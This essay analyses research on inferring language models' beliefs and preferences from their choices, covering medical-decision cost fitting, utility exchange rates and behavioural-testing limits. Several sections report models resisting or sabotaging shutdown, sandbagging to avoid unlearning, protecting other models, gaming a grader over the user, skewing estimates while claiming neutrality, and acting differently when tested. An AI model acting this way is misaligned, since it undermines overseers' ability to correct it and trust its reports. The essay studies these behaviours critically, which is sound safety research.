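In a letter to Savage, Robert Aumann objected with the example of a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. Suppose the man thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and we let him choose between a bet that pays $100 if she lives and one that pays $100 if she dies. He takes the first bet, because money would mean little to him without her. If the $100 is worth three times as much to him when she lives, he bets the same way as someone who puts her chances at 75% and values money equally in both cases.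 Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1974 that observation can't separate tastes from beliefs when utility depends on the state of the world, and his work on insurance took the probabilities as given.

The umbrella owner is an easier case. We can ask her to bet a small sum on the weather, since a dollar is presumably worth about the same to her whether or not it rains. Nobody knows of a prize that a language model values equally in every state of the world, and nobody knows whether it values prizes at all.

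### Two explanations of a cautious diagnosis

Suppose a model reports disease whenever the true chance exceeds 20%, and a missed case is *r* times as bad as a false alarm. If the model believes the chance is *p*, it should report disease when *rp* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). If the model's beliefs are accurate, a threshold of 20% implies *r* = 4.

The model may instead weigh the two errors equally and overestimate the chance of disease. If it multiplies the true odds by 4, it turns a chance of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) into 50% (even odds), which is the right threshold for equal costs. In general, any combination in which the cost ratio times the distortion of the odds equals 4 gives the same diagnoses:

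| Cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm | What the model does to the odds | Its estimate when the true chance is 20% | Threshold if we correct its estimates | Threshold if we make it weigh errors equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Halves them | 11% | 11% | 67% |
| 4 | Nothing | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | Doubles them | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | Multiplies them by 4 | 50% | 50% | 20% |

The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the model. A hospital that considers the errors equally serious should correct the costs in the second row and the estimates in the fourth. The last two columns also suggest testing whether the model's threshold moves when it is given accurate probabilities. This test works only if the new probabilities don't change the model's costs.

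### Fitting costs to a model's diagnoses

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, try to separate what a model wants from what it believes by asking for its beliefs directly. They give the model a patient's details and ask for the probability of a condition. In a separate prompt with the same details, they ask whether it can make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. If it says it can't decide, they count that as deferring.

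They then look for the costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that make the model's choices most probable, given its stated probabilities. The choice rule is the Boltzmann formula with expected costs in place of returns. As with reward models, the unit is arbitrary, so only the ratios between costs are identifiable, even if the stated probabilities are exactly the ones the model uses.

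The cases came from four medical domains. For structural heart disease and diabetes, Yamin and colleagues used public patient data. For fever and crying in infants and children, they used probability models specified by clinicians. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. To measure consistency, they counted how often a model's actual decision was the best one given its stated probability and a set of costs:

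| Model | Costs the model reports | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted, with its own estimate in the prompt | Fitted, with a reference probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

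The costs that models reported were poor guides to their decisions. All the models overstated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, compared with the ratio implied by their choices. Asking about a specific patient instead of the whole domain made little difference for GPT-5 with high reasoning (57.9%) and made DeepSeek-R1's reports worse (32.4%). The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match the same decisions. High consistency can also tell us little about how the models weigh the two kinds of error. In some settings they nearly always deferred, and a deferral cost close to zero is enough to explain that.

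Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, but some stopped short, some overshot and a minority moved the wrong way, most often with DeepSeek-R1. To test whether the fitted costs were more than a summary, the researchers used them to predict how much each instruction would reduce losses. Predictions that assumed the model fully adopted the new costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the predictions used the costs fitted to the model's decisions after the instruction. The effect of these instructions can therefore be described fairly well as a change in costs with no change in beliefs.

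Supplying a probability in the prompt changed the models' apparent preferences as well as their beliefs, so the experiment suggested by the diagnosis table fails here. If only beliefs had changed, we could predict the improvement by replacing the old probability and keeping the old preferences between deferring and a wrong diagnosis. Those predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement. Allowing the preferences to change as well raised the correlation to 0.75. With a probability in the prompt, the models deferred less, as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis.

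### What if the stated belief isn't the one in use?

The models also changed their decisions when the probability in the prompt was their own earlier estimate. If a model was already using that estimate, repeating it should have made no difference. Yamin and colleagues interpret the change as a shift in effective preferences. Another explanation is that the model's ordinary decisions don't use the number it gives when asked. The prompt's wording may also contribute, because "Can you make a decision?" can be read as asking whether there is enough information. A model that answers no may not be weighing the drawbacks of deferring.

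Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the stated beliefs could distort their results. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio in the ordinary condition by at most 2.5%. Averaging five answers to the same question changed the ratio by less than 2%. These are good checks for random error, but they wouldn't detect a model that consistently outputs 20% and acts on 50%.

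Such an error could be large. Suppose a model diagnoses disease when its stated probability is above 60%, rules it out below 10%, and defers in between. Taken at face value, these thresholds imply that the model treats deferring as 0.4 times as bad as a false alarm and a missed case as 4 times as bad. But if the model acts on odds twice as high as the ones it states, its real thresholds are 75% and about 18%, and it treats a missed case as only about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Deferral gives us another threshold to observe, but we also don't know how bad the model considers deferring.

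Yamin and colleagues also use two tests of whether a stated probability works as a belief. Once we know the probability, learning whether the patient is ill shouldn't help us predict the model's decision. The model should also diagnose disease more often as the probability rises. A model that doubles the stated odds before acting would pass both tests, because doubling neither loses information nor changes how the patients rank by probability. Passing the tests therefore doesn't establish that the model acts on the number it states, although failing them can show that the stated belief is incomplete.

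Some evidence suggests that stated beliefs depend on what is at stake. When Yamin and colleagues included the costs of errors in the question about probability, Llama's answers differed from its ordinary ones by about 0.22, compared with 0.10 between repeated ordinary answers, even though the cost of missing a disease has no bearing on whether a patient has it. Using these alternative beliefs changed the fitted ratios of missed cases to false alarms little for the other three models, but changed Llama's typical ratio by about 0.6.

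Researchers can try to read beliefs from the model's internal activity instead. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input) to estimate where an agent in a maze believed it was. They separately inferred its values from its moves. In three illustrative failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. A strange preference or a failure to use the information could explain those moves, but missing information doesn't. In unfamiliar states, the inferred values predicted only 45% of moves after the model had reasoned and 29% before. Guessing among the four directions would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues therefore say their measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

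### Why deception is hard to label

Deception is a hard case because calling a statement deceptive requires claims about both a belief and a goal. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. Testing a detector for such attempts requires examples that we can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they argue that we don't have enough of them.

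We ordinarily explain behaviour by beliefs, desires and actions, and knowing two of the three helps us work out the third. If a dog wants food and walks to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. We can usually make a reasonable guess about what an animal wants, such as food, safety or a mate. With a language model, we are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and have only its actions to go on. If the model only converses, its actions are all statements, so it may do nothing else that could contradict them.

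In one test, a model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents after a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that it was. This contradicts the facts in the prompt, so the test's scoring would count it as dishonest. But Gemini also described the agent snapping to attention and holding the president's gaze, so it may have been writing fiction for a user who, as far as it could tell, knew it was fiction.

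Gemini's beliefs may also change with the prompt. After most prompts like the secret service one, telling Gemini to stop role-playing was enough to make it identify itself correctly. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. They think this prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about its identity, in which case it was being honest when it called itself Qwen. A researcher who establishes what a model believes in one conversation therefore can't assume it believes the same in another.

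A wrong answer can also come from an attempt to follow instructions. In another test, researchers posed as a user who wanted to build a bioweapon. They asked Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would make the project succeed, and told it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who wanted to mislead the user would be unlikely to add that explanation. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was trying to refuse while keeping to the required format, though they allow that it may have wanted to deceive the user but lacked the skill.

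Their argument doesn't show that models never deceive strategically. When a model writes out a plan to mislead someone in its reasoning, it is usually clear that the output should be labeled deceptive, and Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models. But a detector tested only on those cases might be detecting only the written plan, and would then miss a model that deceived without writing one. Training a chosen belief into a model doesn't remove the problem, because researchers still have to check that the model holds it.

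### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The models were working through maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently interfered with the mechanism, sometimes even after being warned to allow the shutdown. Many readers took this as a sign that models want to survive.

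Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a different explanation. The user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing, without saying which mattered more. The researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each version of the instructions:

| What the user's instructions said | Gemini proceeded to shutdown at once |
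|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

Saving results or looking at a file first counted as failing to comply, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs under each version of the clarified instructions.

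If Gemini was trying to do what the user wanted, the clarification corrected its belief about what the user wanted. If it was trying to survive, the clarification gave it no new reason to accept shutdown, unless it cared more about obeying. The results are therefore evidence against a survival drive strong enough to override a clear instruction, but they are compatible with a weaker one. Being wiped and replaced is also a threat only to a model that believes it will happen. In its reasoning, Gemini often suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. It did so in 33% of the runs in which it failed to follow the original instructions, and in 89% of the failures after a warning.

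A control experiment gives better evidence about the motive. When the shutdown request came after the models had finished the maths, all three complied every time, without any special instruction about priorities. An agent that wanted to finish its task would have had no reason to resist at that point, while one that wanted to keep running for its own sake would have had as much reason as before.

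Palisade tested its own clarified instructions and found that some resistance remained. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and agreed that it worked less well than DeepMind's. A Palisade researcher replied that the team had never claimed to find a survival drive, and that a drive to complete tasks explained much of the behaviour. The researcher also pointed out that, among the vast number of possible prompts, some can be expected to remove a behaviour, so finding one doesn't explain why the behaviour occurred. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes that people also find such behaviour by deliberately searching for it, which leaves its frequency in ordinary use unclear.

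The more substantial disagreement is about how reassuring a task-completion motive is. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is the reasoning that worries people about advanced AI, since staying on helps with almost any task. On this view, the clear instruction outweighed the reasoning but didn't remove it. One of the investigators replied that noticing that a shutdown will interrupt the current task is different from having learned a general tendency toward self-preservation in training. Noticing the interruption is enough to explain the experiment. I think the investigator is right about what the experiment shows, and the commenter is right that a model with no wish to survive could still resist shutdown on a long task when nobody has told it which instruction comes first.

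### Later evidence about self-preservation

*How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), by researchers advised by two members of the Google DeepMind team, reports a similar pattern in another test. DeepSeek-R1 read that it would not be deployed, and would undergo "unlearning", if it scored above 50% on some easy arithmetic. It scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its reasoning suggested it thought the user wanted a low score, because the prompt said the aim was to see whether it could be deployed. Two rewritten versions of the test, meant to remove that impression, cut the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%. For o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to zero, but the team later said it was less sure of the explanation in that case because it couldn't read o3's full reasoning.

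The rewritten versions changed more than what the user seemed to want. One marked the passage about consequences as something for models to ignore, and the other moved it to a log at the bottom of a longer file. A model that cared about being deployed might have scored well just because it gave the threat less attention. The companion post *Why did my model do that* (2026) considers changing the prompt by far the best way to test an explanation, but raises the same problem, that it is hard to know what a change to the prompt actually alters. It recommends combining several methods whose errors are unlikely to coincide.

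*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) keeps the facts the same and changes the model's role. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a model decides whether to replace a deployed system with a slightly better one, once as the deployed system and once as its replacement. Of 23 models, 13 recommended keeping the old system in the first role but switching in the second in more than 40% of scenarios. The rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 without reasoning and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

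Such reversals show that the role affects the decision, but a model that treats its role as an instruction to argue for one side would also produce them. Telling one Qwen model to accept replacement cut its rate of reversals from 76.6% to 32.1%. This drop could reflect either a weak self-preservation motive or a conflict between the role and the new instruction. Migliarini and colleagues say that the rate does not measure underlying motivations. A low rate is also ambiguous. In a test with real benchmark scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with weaker results, so its consistency may reflect deference more than careful weighing of the evidence.

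More motives are possible when models protect each other. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers saw models act to prevent other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human concern for others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

An incident at OpenAI avoids the objection that the situation was artificial. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, an internal model working as a research assistant read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an external job to restart itself, but instead saved handover notes, warned the researchers about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI,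 said that this was not misalignment, but that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. A conscientious assistant might have done all of this to keep the research going, but so might one that wanted to keep running. Google DeepMind could compare the two motives by sending the shutdown request after the work was done, but here the work was unfinished.

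## What do the utilities measured in language models show?

The shutdown experiments test one suspected motive at a time. A more ambitious approach is to fit a utility function to a model's choices between hundreds of outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) does this with 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid impact. It concludes that value systems have emerged in language models and become more coherent as models grow. It also reports that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

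### From forced choices to exchange rates

In each question, the researchers described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked the model to reply with the letter of the one whose implied state of the world it would prefer. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times, then swapped the two outcomes and asked again. The share of answers favouring outcome *x* over outcome *y*, across both orders, estimates the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y*. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of the pairs, concentrating on those that seemed close in utility and on outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons.

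As Fang and colleagues did for people who disagree, they then fitted Thurstone's model, which gives each outcome a mean utility and a standard deviation. The unit is again free, but the whole list has only one free constant, instead of one for each prompt, because the comparisons link all the outcomes.

To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues vary the quantity of each good, such as the number of people from a given country who survive a terminal illness. They fit a logarithmic curve to the utility of *N* units of good *X*:

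$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Two quantities are worth the same when their curves give the same utility. If both goods have the slope *a*, one unit of *X* is worth $e^{(b_X - b_Y)/a}$ units of *Y*. For example, if the slope is 0.5 for both Japanese and American lives, and *b* is 0.91 higher for Japanese lives, one Japanese life is worth $e^{1.82}$, or about 6.2, American lives. If the slope were 0.25, the same gap would make it worth about 38. So a modest preference between countries can produce a very large exchange rate when a model's answers barely respond to the number of people.

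If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the quantity. Suppose *X* has a slope of 1 and a *b* of 0, while *Y* has a slope of 0.5 and a *b* of 1. Then 10 units of *X* are worth about 13.5 of *Y*, but 100 units of *X* are worth about 1,350 of *Y*.

### The main claims

The paper's main text reports results for 18 open and 5 proprietary models, though an appendix lists 33 in all. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples. In larger models, a utility function also fitted the choices better, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes, and utilities were more like those of other large models.

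The low rate of cycles shows that a single score can summarise a model's answers to these questions, but it gives little evidence of what the score measures. A program that always picks the longer of two descriptions, or the one that sounds more pleasant, would also produce no cycles, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly.

Some of the other claims depend on the arbitrary unit and zero of each model's utility scale:

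| Finding | What it uses | Does a new unit or zero for one model change it? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few preference cycles | The order of outcomes | No | The wording of the question |
| A certain sum is worth as much as a car | A point of indifference | No | The treatment of position effects |
| Larger models value gambles more consistently | Sizes of errors in utility, compared across models | Yes | The choice of gambles |
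| Large models have similar utilities | Cosine similarity between lists of utilities | A new zero does | The choice of outcomes |
| GPT-4o discounts future money hyperbolically | Points of indifference | No | How utility rises with money |
| One Japanese life is worth about ten American lives | A utility gap divided by a slope | No | The logarithmic curve and the wording |

The errors for gambles are in units of utility, so halving all of a model's utilities halves its errors without making it more consistent. Rescaling the utilities first would help, as it does for reward models, but the result would depend on which outcomes are included.

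The cosine similarity between two models' utilities depends on where each scale puts its zero, which is arbitrary. Suppose one model gives three outcomes utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.71, although they rank the outcomes in opposite orders. If we subtract each model's average first, the similarity is −1. Anyone using cosine similarity to claim that models' values are converging therefore needs to centre the utilities first.

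The discounting result comes from asking models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $4,000 in two years, Mazeika and colleagues' method, which assumes utility is proportional to money, gives money in two years a weight of 1/4. If utility instead rises with the square root of money, the weight is 1/2. The same choices therefore fit different discount curves, depending on how utility is assumed to vary with money.

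### When the answer is always "A"

Models sometimes choose by position. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" when it had no clear preference.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models forced to pick a letter express indifference by picking the same one in both orders. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into an even split, and utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict new choices much better. The effect is also rarer in larger models, as we would expect if they have fewer near-ties.

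The improved fit is good evidence that position effects don't make the answers meaningless, but it doesn't show that the model is exactly indifferent between the two outcomes. If a model adds a fixed bonus to whichever outcome comes first, it will answer "A" in both orders whenever the two utilities differ by less than the bonus. A car worth $2,500 to the model and one worth $4,000 might then both look equal to $3,000. Researchers can narrow this range by changing the amount of money in small steps and recording when the model starts choosing the same outcome in both orders.

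In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) make the broader objection that binary forced choices mix genuine preferences with effects of the question's format.

### Stating what is lost

A reader reran the released code and posted a reanalysis under the paper's announcement on the forum LessWrong. The original questions compared, for example, saving 600 Christians from terminal illness with saving 500 Muslims. The reader added the cost of each choice, so that the first option became saving 600 Christians while 500 Muslims die. GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to equality:

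| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | With losses stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

In this test, the order of the groups stayed the same but the amounts changed. The reader doubted that the remaining differences could be distinguished from noise.

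Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks on wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels, rephrased the request and put the questions after long software engineering logs. The utilities from these versions were highly correlated. But a correlation across a broad list of outcomes can stay high while an exchange rate changes a lot. Suppose the utilities run from −3 to 3 and the slope for lives is 0.2. Moving from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7 then takes a shift of only 0.26 in the gap between the two curves, which would hardly affect a correlation across hundreds of outcomes.

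The reader suspected that the models interpreted the original question as asking which news they would rather hear. News that someone in the United States has recovered from malaria also implies that someone there had malaria, which is unusual and might mean an outbreak. In Nigeria, where malaria is common, the same news is simply good. As with the umbrella, the choice depends on beliefs as well as utilities, so a model could prefer the Nigerian rescue without valuing Nigerians more.

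The paper's first author replied that the team had intended something close to this. Each option was an observation, and the model was supposed to evaluate the state of the world it implied, relative to an assumed baseline. Options that state the deaths describe different states of the world, so the author wouldn't expect exactly the same utilities. The author added that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so news of it should have no further implications. It was also already clear from the questions about terminal illness, according to the author, that only one group would be saved.

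The point about baselines is a reasonable defence of the fitted utilities, but it doesn't support the claim about trading lives. In a trade, one group lives and the other dies, and the reader's wording describes that more directly. If the original wording had made the trade clear, spelling it out shouldn't have reduced the exchange rate so much.

The author also agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought exchange rates much closer to 1. The author compared this to the difference between fast, intuitive judgement and slow, deliberate judgement in people. If so, exchange rates measured from one-letter answers may poorly predict the choices of a deployed model that reasons before it acts.

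### Newer models and other framings

Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* applied a similar method to later models and found that large differences persisted. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers implied that saving a white person was worth an eighth as much as saving a black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally but valued white people about a twentieth as much as the others. Only Grok 4 Fast was roughly egalitarian across race and sex. These results suggest that the pattern was not limited to GPT-4o, but they don't show that the amounts would stay the same under the reader's change of wording.

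Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other group in the immigration test, and "illegal aliens" less than any group except immigration enforcement agents, even though the two terms refer to largely the same people. This is hard to explain as a preference about people. The difference must come from what the words suggest, either about the people or about whoever is asking. Researchers could check other rankings the same way by describing each group in several ways.

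Framing also affects choices about money. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studied open-weight models in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another who has no say. Most of the models favoured equal splits, and the aversion to inequality estimated from their choices was stronger than is typical of people. When the researchers hid the social context, for instance by presenting the split as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. In a simulated job search, where each decision affects later ones, the models' choices were harder to explain by any stable preference.

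*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences fitted to one-off choices with preferences fitted to play in strategic games. The one-off choices implied more concern for the partner's payoff than the games did. For every language model, the estimated weight on the environment was high in the one-off choices and much lower in the games. The estimated weight on inequality was close to zero in both settings, unlike in Cook and colleagues' dictator games. An even split can come from caring about the other player's payoff or from disliking inequality, so the difference from Cook and colleagues' result may come partly from how each utility model attributes even splits to these two motives.

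### Do preferred outcomes make models work harder?

If a model cares about an outcome, we might expect it to act to bring it about. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. However, naming a favourite in a hypothetical case is not very different from choosing between A and B.

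Training a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of its open-ended answers that matched its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The training changed the model's ranking of options considerably, but the ranking still predicted its open-ended answers poorly.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models their preferred outcomes as a reward for good work. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: religions, countries, animal species and political policies. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, so the rankings were highly coherent. Each model then entered writing competitions in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top or bottom third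 of that model's ranking.

The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

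Zhou and Ackerman used three controls to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect it:

| What differed between the two prompts | Which entry the percentage refers to | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred or a dispreferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| An added plea for maximum effort, or none | Plea for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
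| A harmful outcome, or no stated outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The plea for effort produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the null result can't be due to insensitive tasks or judges. The harmful outcomes, a control in the same competition format, show that the models didn't simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality either.

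The result is strong evidence that these models' rankings don't act as ordinary incentives for better writing, but weaker evidence that the rankings have no effect on behaviour. A conscientious translator may care deeply about which charity a client supports and still translate equally well for every client. Training may similarly have taught models to do consistent work unless the user asks for more or the purpose is harmful. The models may also not have treated the sponsor as real, although their response to harmful outcomes is some evidence against this.

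### Evidence that preferences do affect behaviour

Other experiments from 2026 found a connection between models' preferences and their behavior where models had some discretion over what to choose or when to stop. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusal patterns. The effects on task performance were mixed or absent, which fits Zhou and Ackerman's result.

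Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a group of friends asked the model to pick one of two activities at random. GPT-5.5 picked the activities it had rated highly much more often, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often it chose that activity. When GPT-5.5 had a tool that returned the current time, which it could have used as a source of randomness, the correlation was still 0.53. It often decided which activity the time would select only after seeing the time. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias when they reasoned at maximum length.

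This design tests something that forced choices alone cannot, because the ratings came from a different conversation and the user had asked the model to ignore its preferences. But it doesn't establish why the model rated the activities as it did. GPT-5.5 may have been steering the friends towards what it thought was good for them. Betley and colleagues checked this by collecting separate ratings of each activity's benefit to the user, and found that the model's own preferences usually explained its choices better. However, the two sets of ratings were too closely related to rule out that the model was choosing what it thought would benefit the user.

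In an exploratory experiment, the team asked models to send Bitcoin to various recipients using a tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried. Models tried more often for recipients they had said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This looks like the extra effort that Zhou and Ackerman did not find. But the two studies used different models, and retrying a failed payment is a different kind of effort from writing a better essay. A model may also persist because a well-liked charity seems a more legitimate recipient, even if the model doesn't care whether the charity gets the money.

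Another of their experiments is closer to Zhou and Ackerman's, because it also attached an outcome to the model's answer. A user asked for an accurate estimate, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate was above a threshold. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that helped the good cause. Claude models often revised their estimates until the numbers crossed the threshold, even as they wrote in their reasoning that they were being unbiased. The model could bring about the good outcome here by changing a number, whereas in the writing competitions it had to produce better work.

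The bet shows that the donation affected the answer, since the prompts were otherwise the same. It doesn't measure how much the model values the good cause, because a model with strong values and good control over its bias could give the same estimates as one with weak values and poor control. GPT-5.5 shifted its estimates less than the Claude and Gemini models did, but Betley and colleagues say they can't tell whether such differences come from the models' values or from their control over bias.

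### What a stable ranking supports

If a model chooses one outcome over another nearly every time it is asked, whichever outcome is listed first, then every utility function that fits those answers gives the chosen outcome a higher utility. The ranking therefore isn't arbitrary, and it supports a prediction that the model will answer similar questions the same way.

We can treat the ranking as a preference about the outcomes themselves only if it stays the same under changes that don't affect the outcomes, such as renaming a group or stating a loss that was already implied. GPT-4o's ranking of Japanese above American lives stayed the same when the reader changed the wording, so it is better supported than Claude Haiku 4.5's ranking of "undocumented immigrants" above "illegal aliens". The claim that one Japanese life is worth ten American lives to GPT-4o has much less support, because the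 number changed with the wording and with the amount of reasoning.

Predictions about behaviour need evidence from behaviour of the same kind. Yamin and colleagues found that the costs models reported were poor guides to their diagnoses, and a ranking of outcomes can likewise be a poor guide to what a model does. A model's ranking of charities is some reason to expect biased donation advice, and so to test for it, but little reason to expect worse translations for users who support a low-ranked charity. None of these experiments tested whether a model would try to bring about an outcome it ranked highly when nobody had given it a related task.

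## Can experiments or a look inside the model decide between goals that fit its behaviour?

A coding model that wants to help its users and one that wants to please its grader (the program or person that scores its work) will write the same code as long as the grader rewards helpful code. More training on such tasks can't distinguish the two goals, just as more CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right couldn't distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". The goals lead to different behaviour only when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late stage of training OpenAI's o3. A user asked for an odd number, but a block of metadata in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy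 the grader.

### Tests that the model may recognise

Evaluators can write more tests like this, but only a finite number, and a model may recognise a test when it sees one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this situation from three assumptions:

- The evaluators see the model's behaviour in a finite set of situations.
- The model's behaviour can depend on cues that go with being tested, such as the style of the prompts.
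- At least two hypotheses about the model's values imply the same behaviour in every tested situation and different behaviour elsewhere.

The probability of a test transcript depends on the evaluators' messages, the cues and the model's replies. Both hypotheses imply the same replies, so each transcript has the same probability under both, and no way of scoring the transcripts can favour one hypothesis over the other. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability.

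The theorem follows almost directly from its third assumption, which already includes the claim that the two hypotheses agree on the tests. That assumption is easy to satisfy if we allow every conceivable policy, since one of them is "behave well in these 1,000 situations and badly in all others". The theorem therefore rules out proving a model's values by testing alone, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce a model that passes the tests but behaves differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro deliberately built one by fine-tuning a small Llama model to comply when the prompt made clear that it was a test and to behave differently when the prompt only implied it.

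Even a failure outside the tests may not show what the model wants. In an example from the same paper, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use do. One agent passes because it always avoids lava. A second passes because it follows the guardrails, and it gets lost without them. A third wants to save steps and takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. The second and third agents both fail in real use, one through incompetence and the other by choice.

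Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in real use can diverge. Let *I* be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test, which measures how much the observations give away. If tests and real use are equally likely, the probability of any kind of action can differ between them by at most

$$\sqrt{2I}$$

If the model's only cue is right 60% of the time, *I* is about 0.02, and no kind of action can be more than about 20 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. If the cue is right 90% of the time, the limit is 86 points, which is hardly a constraint.

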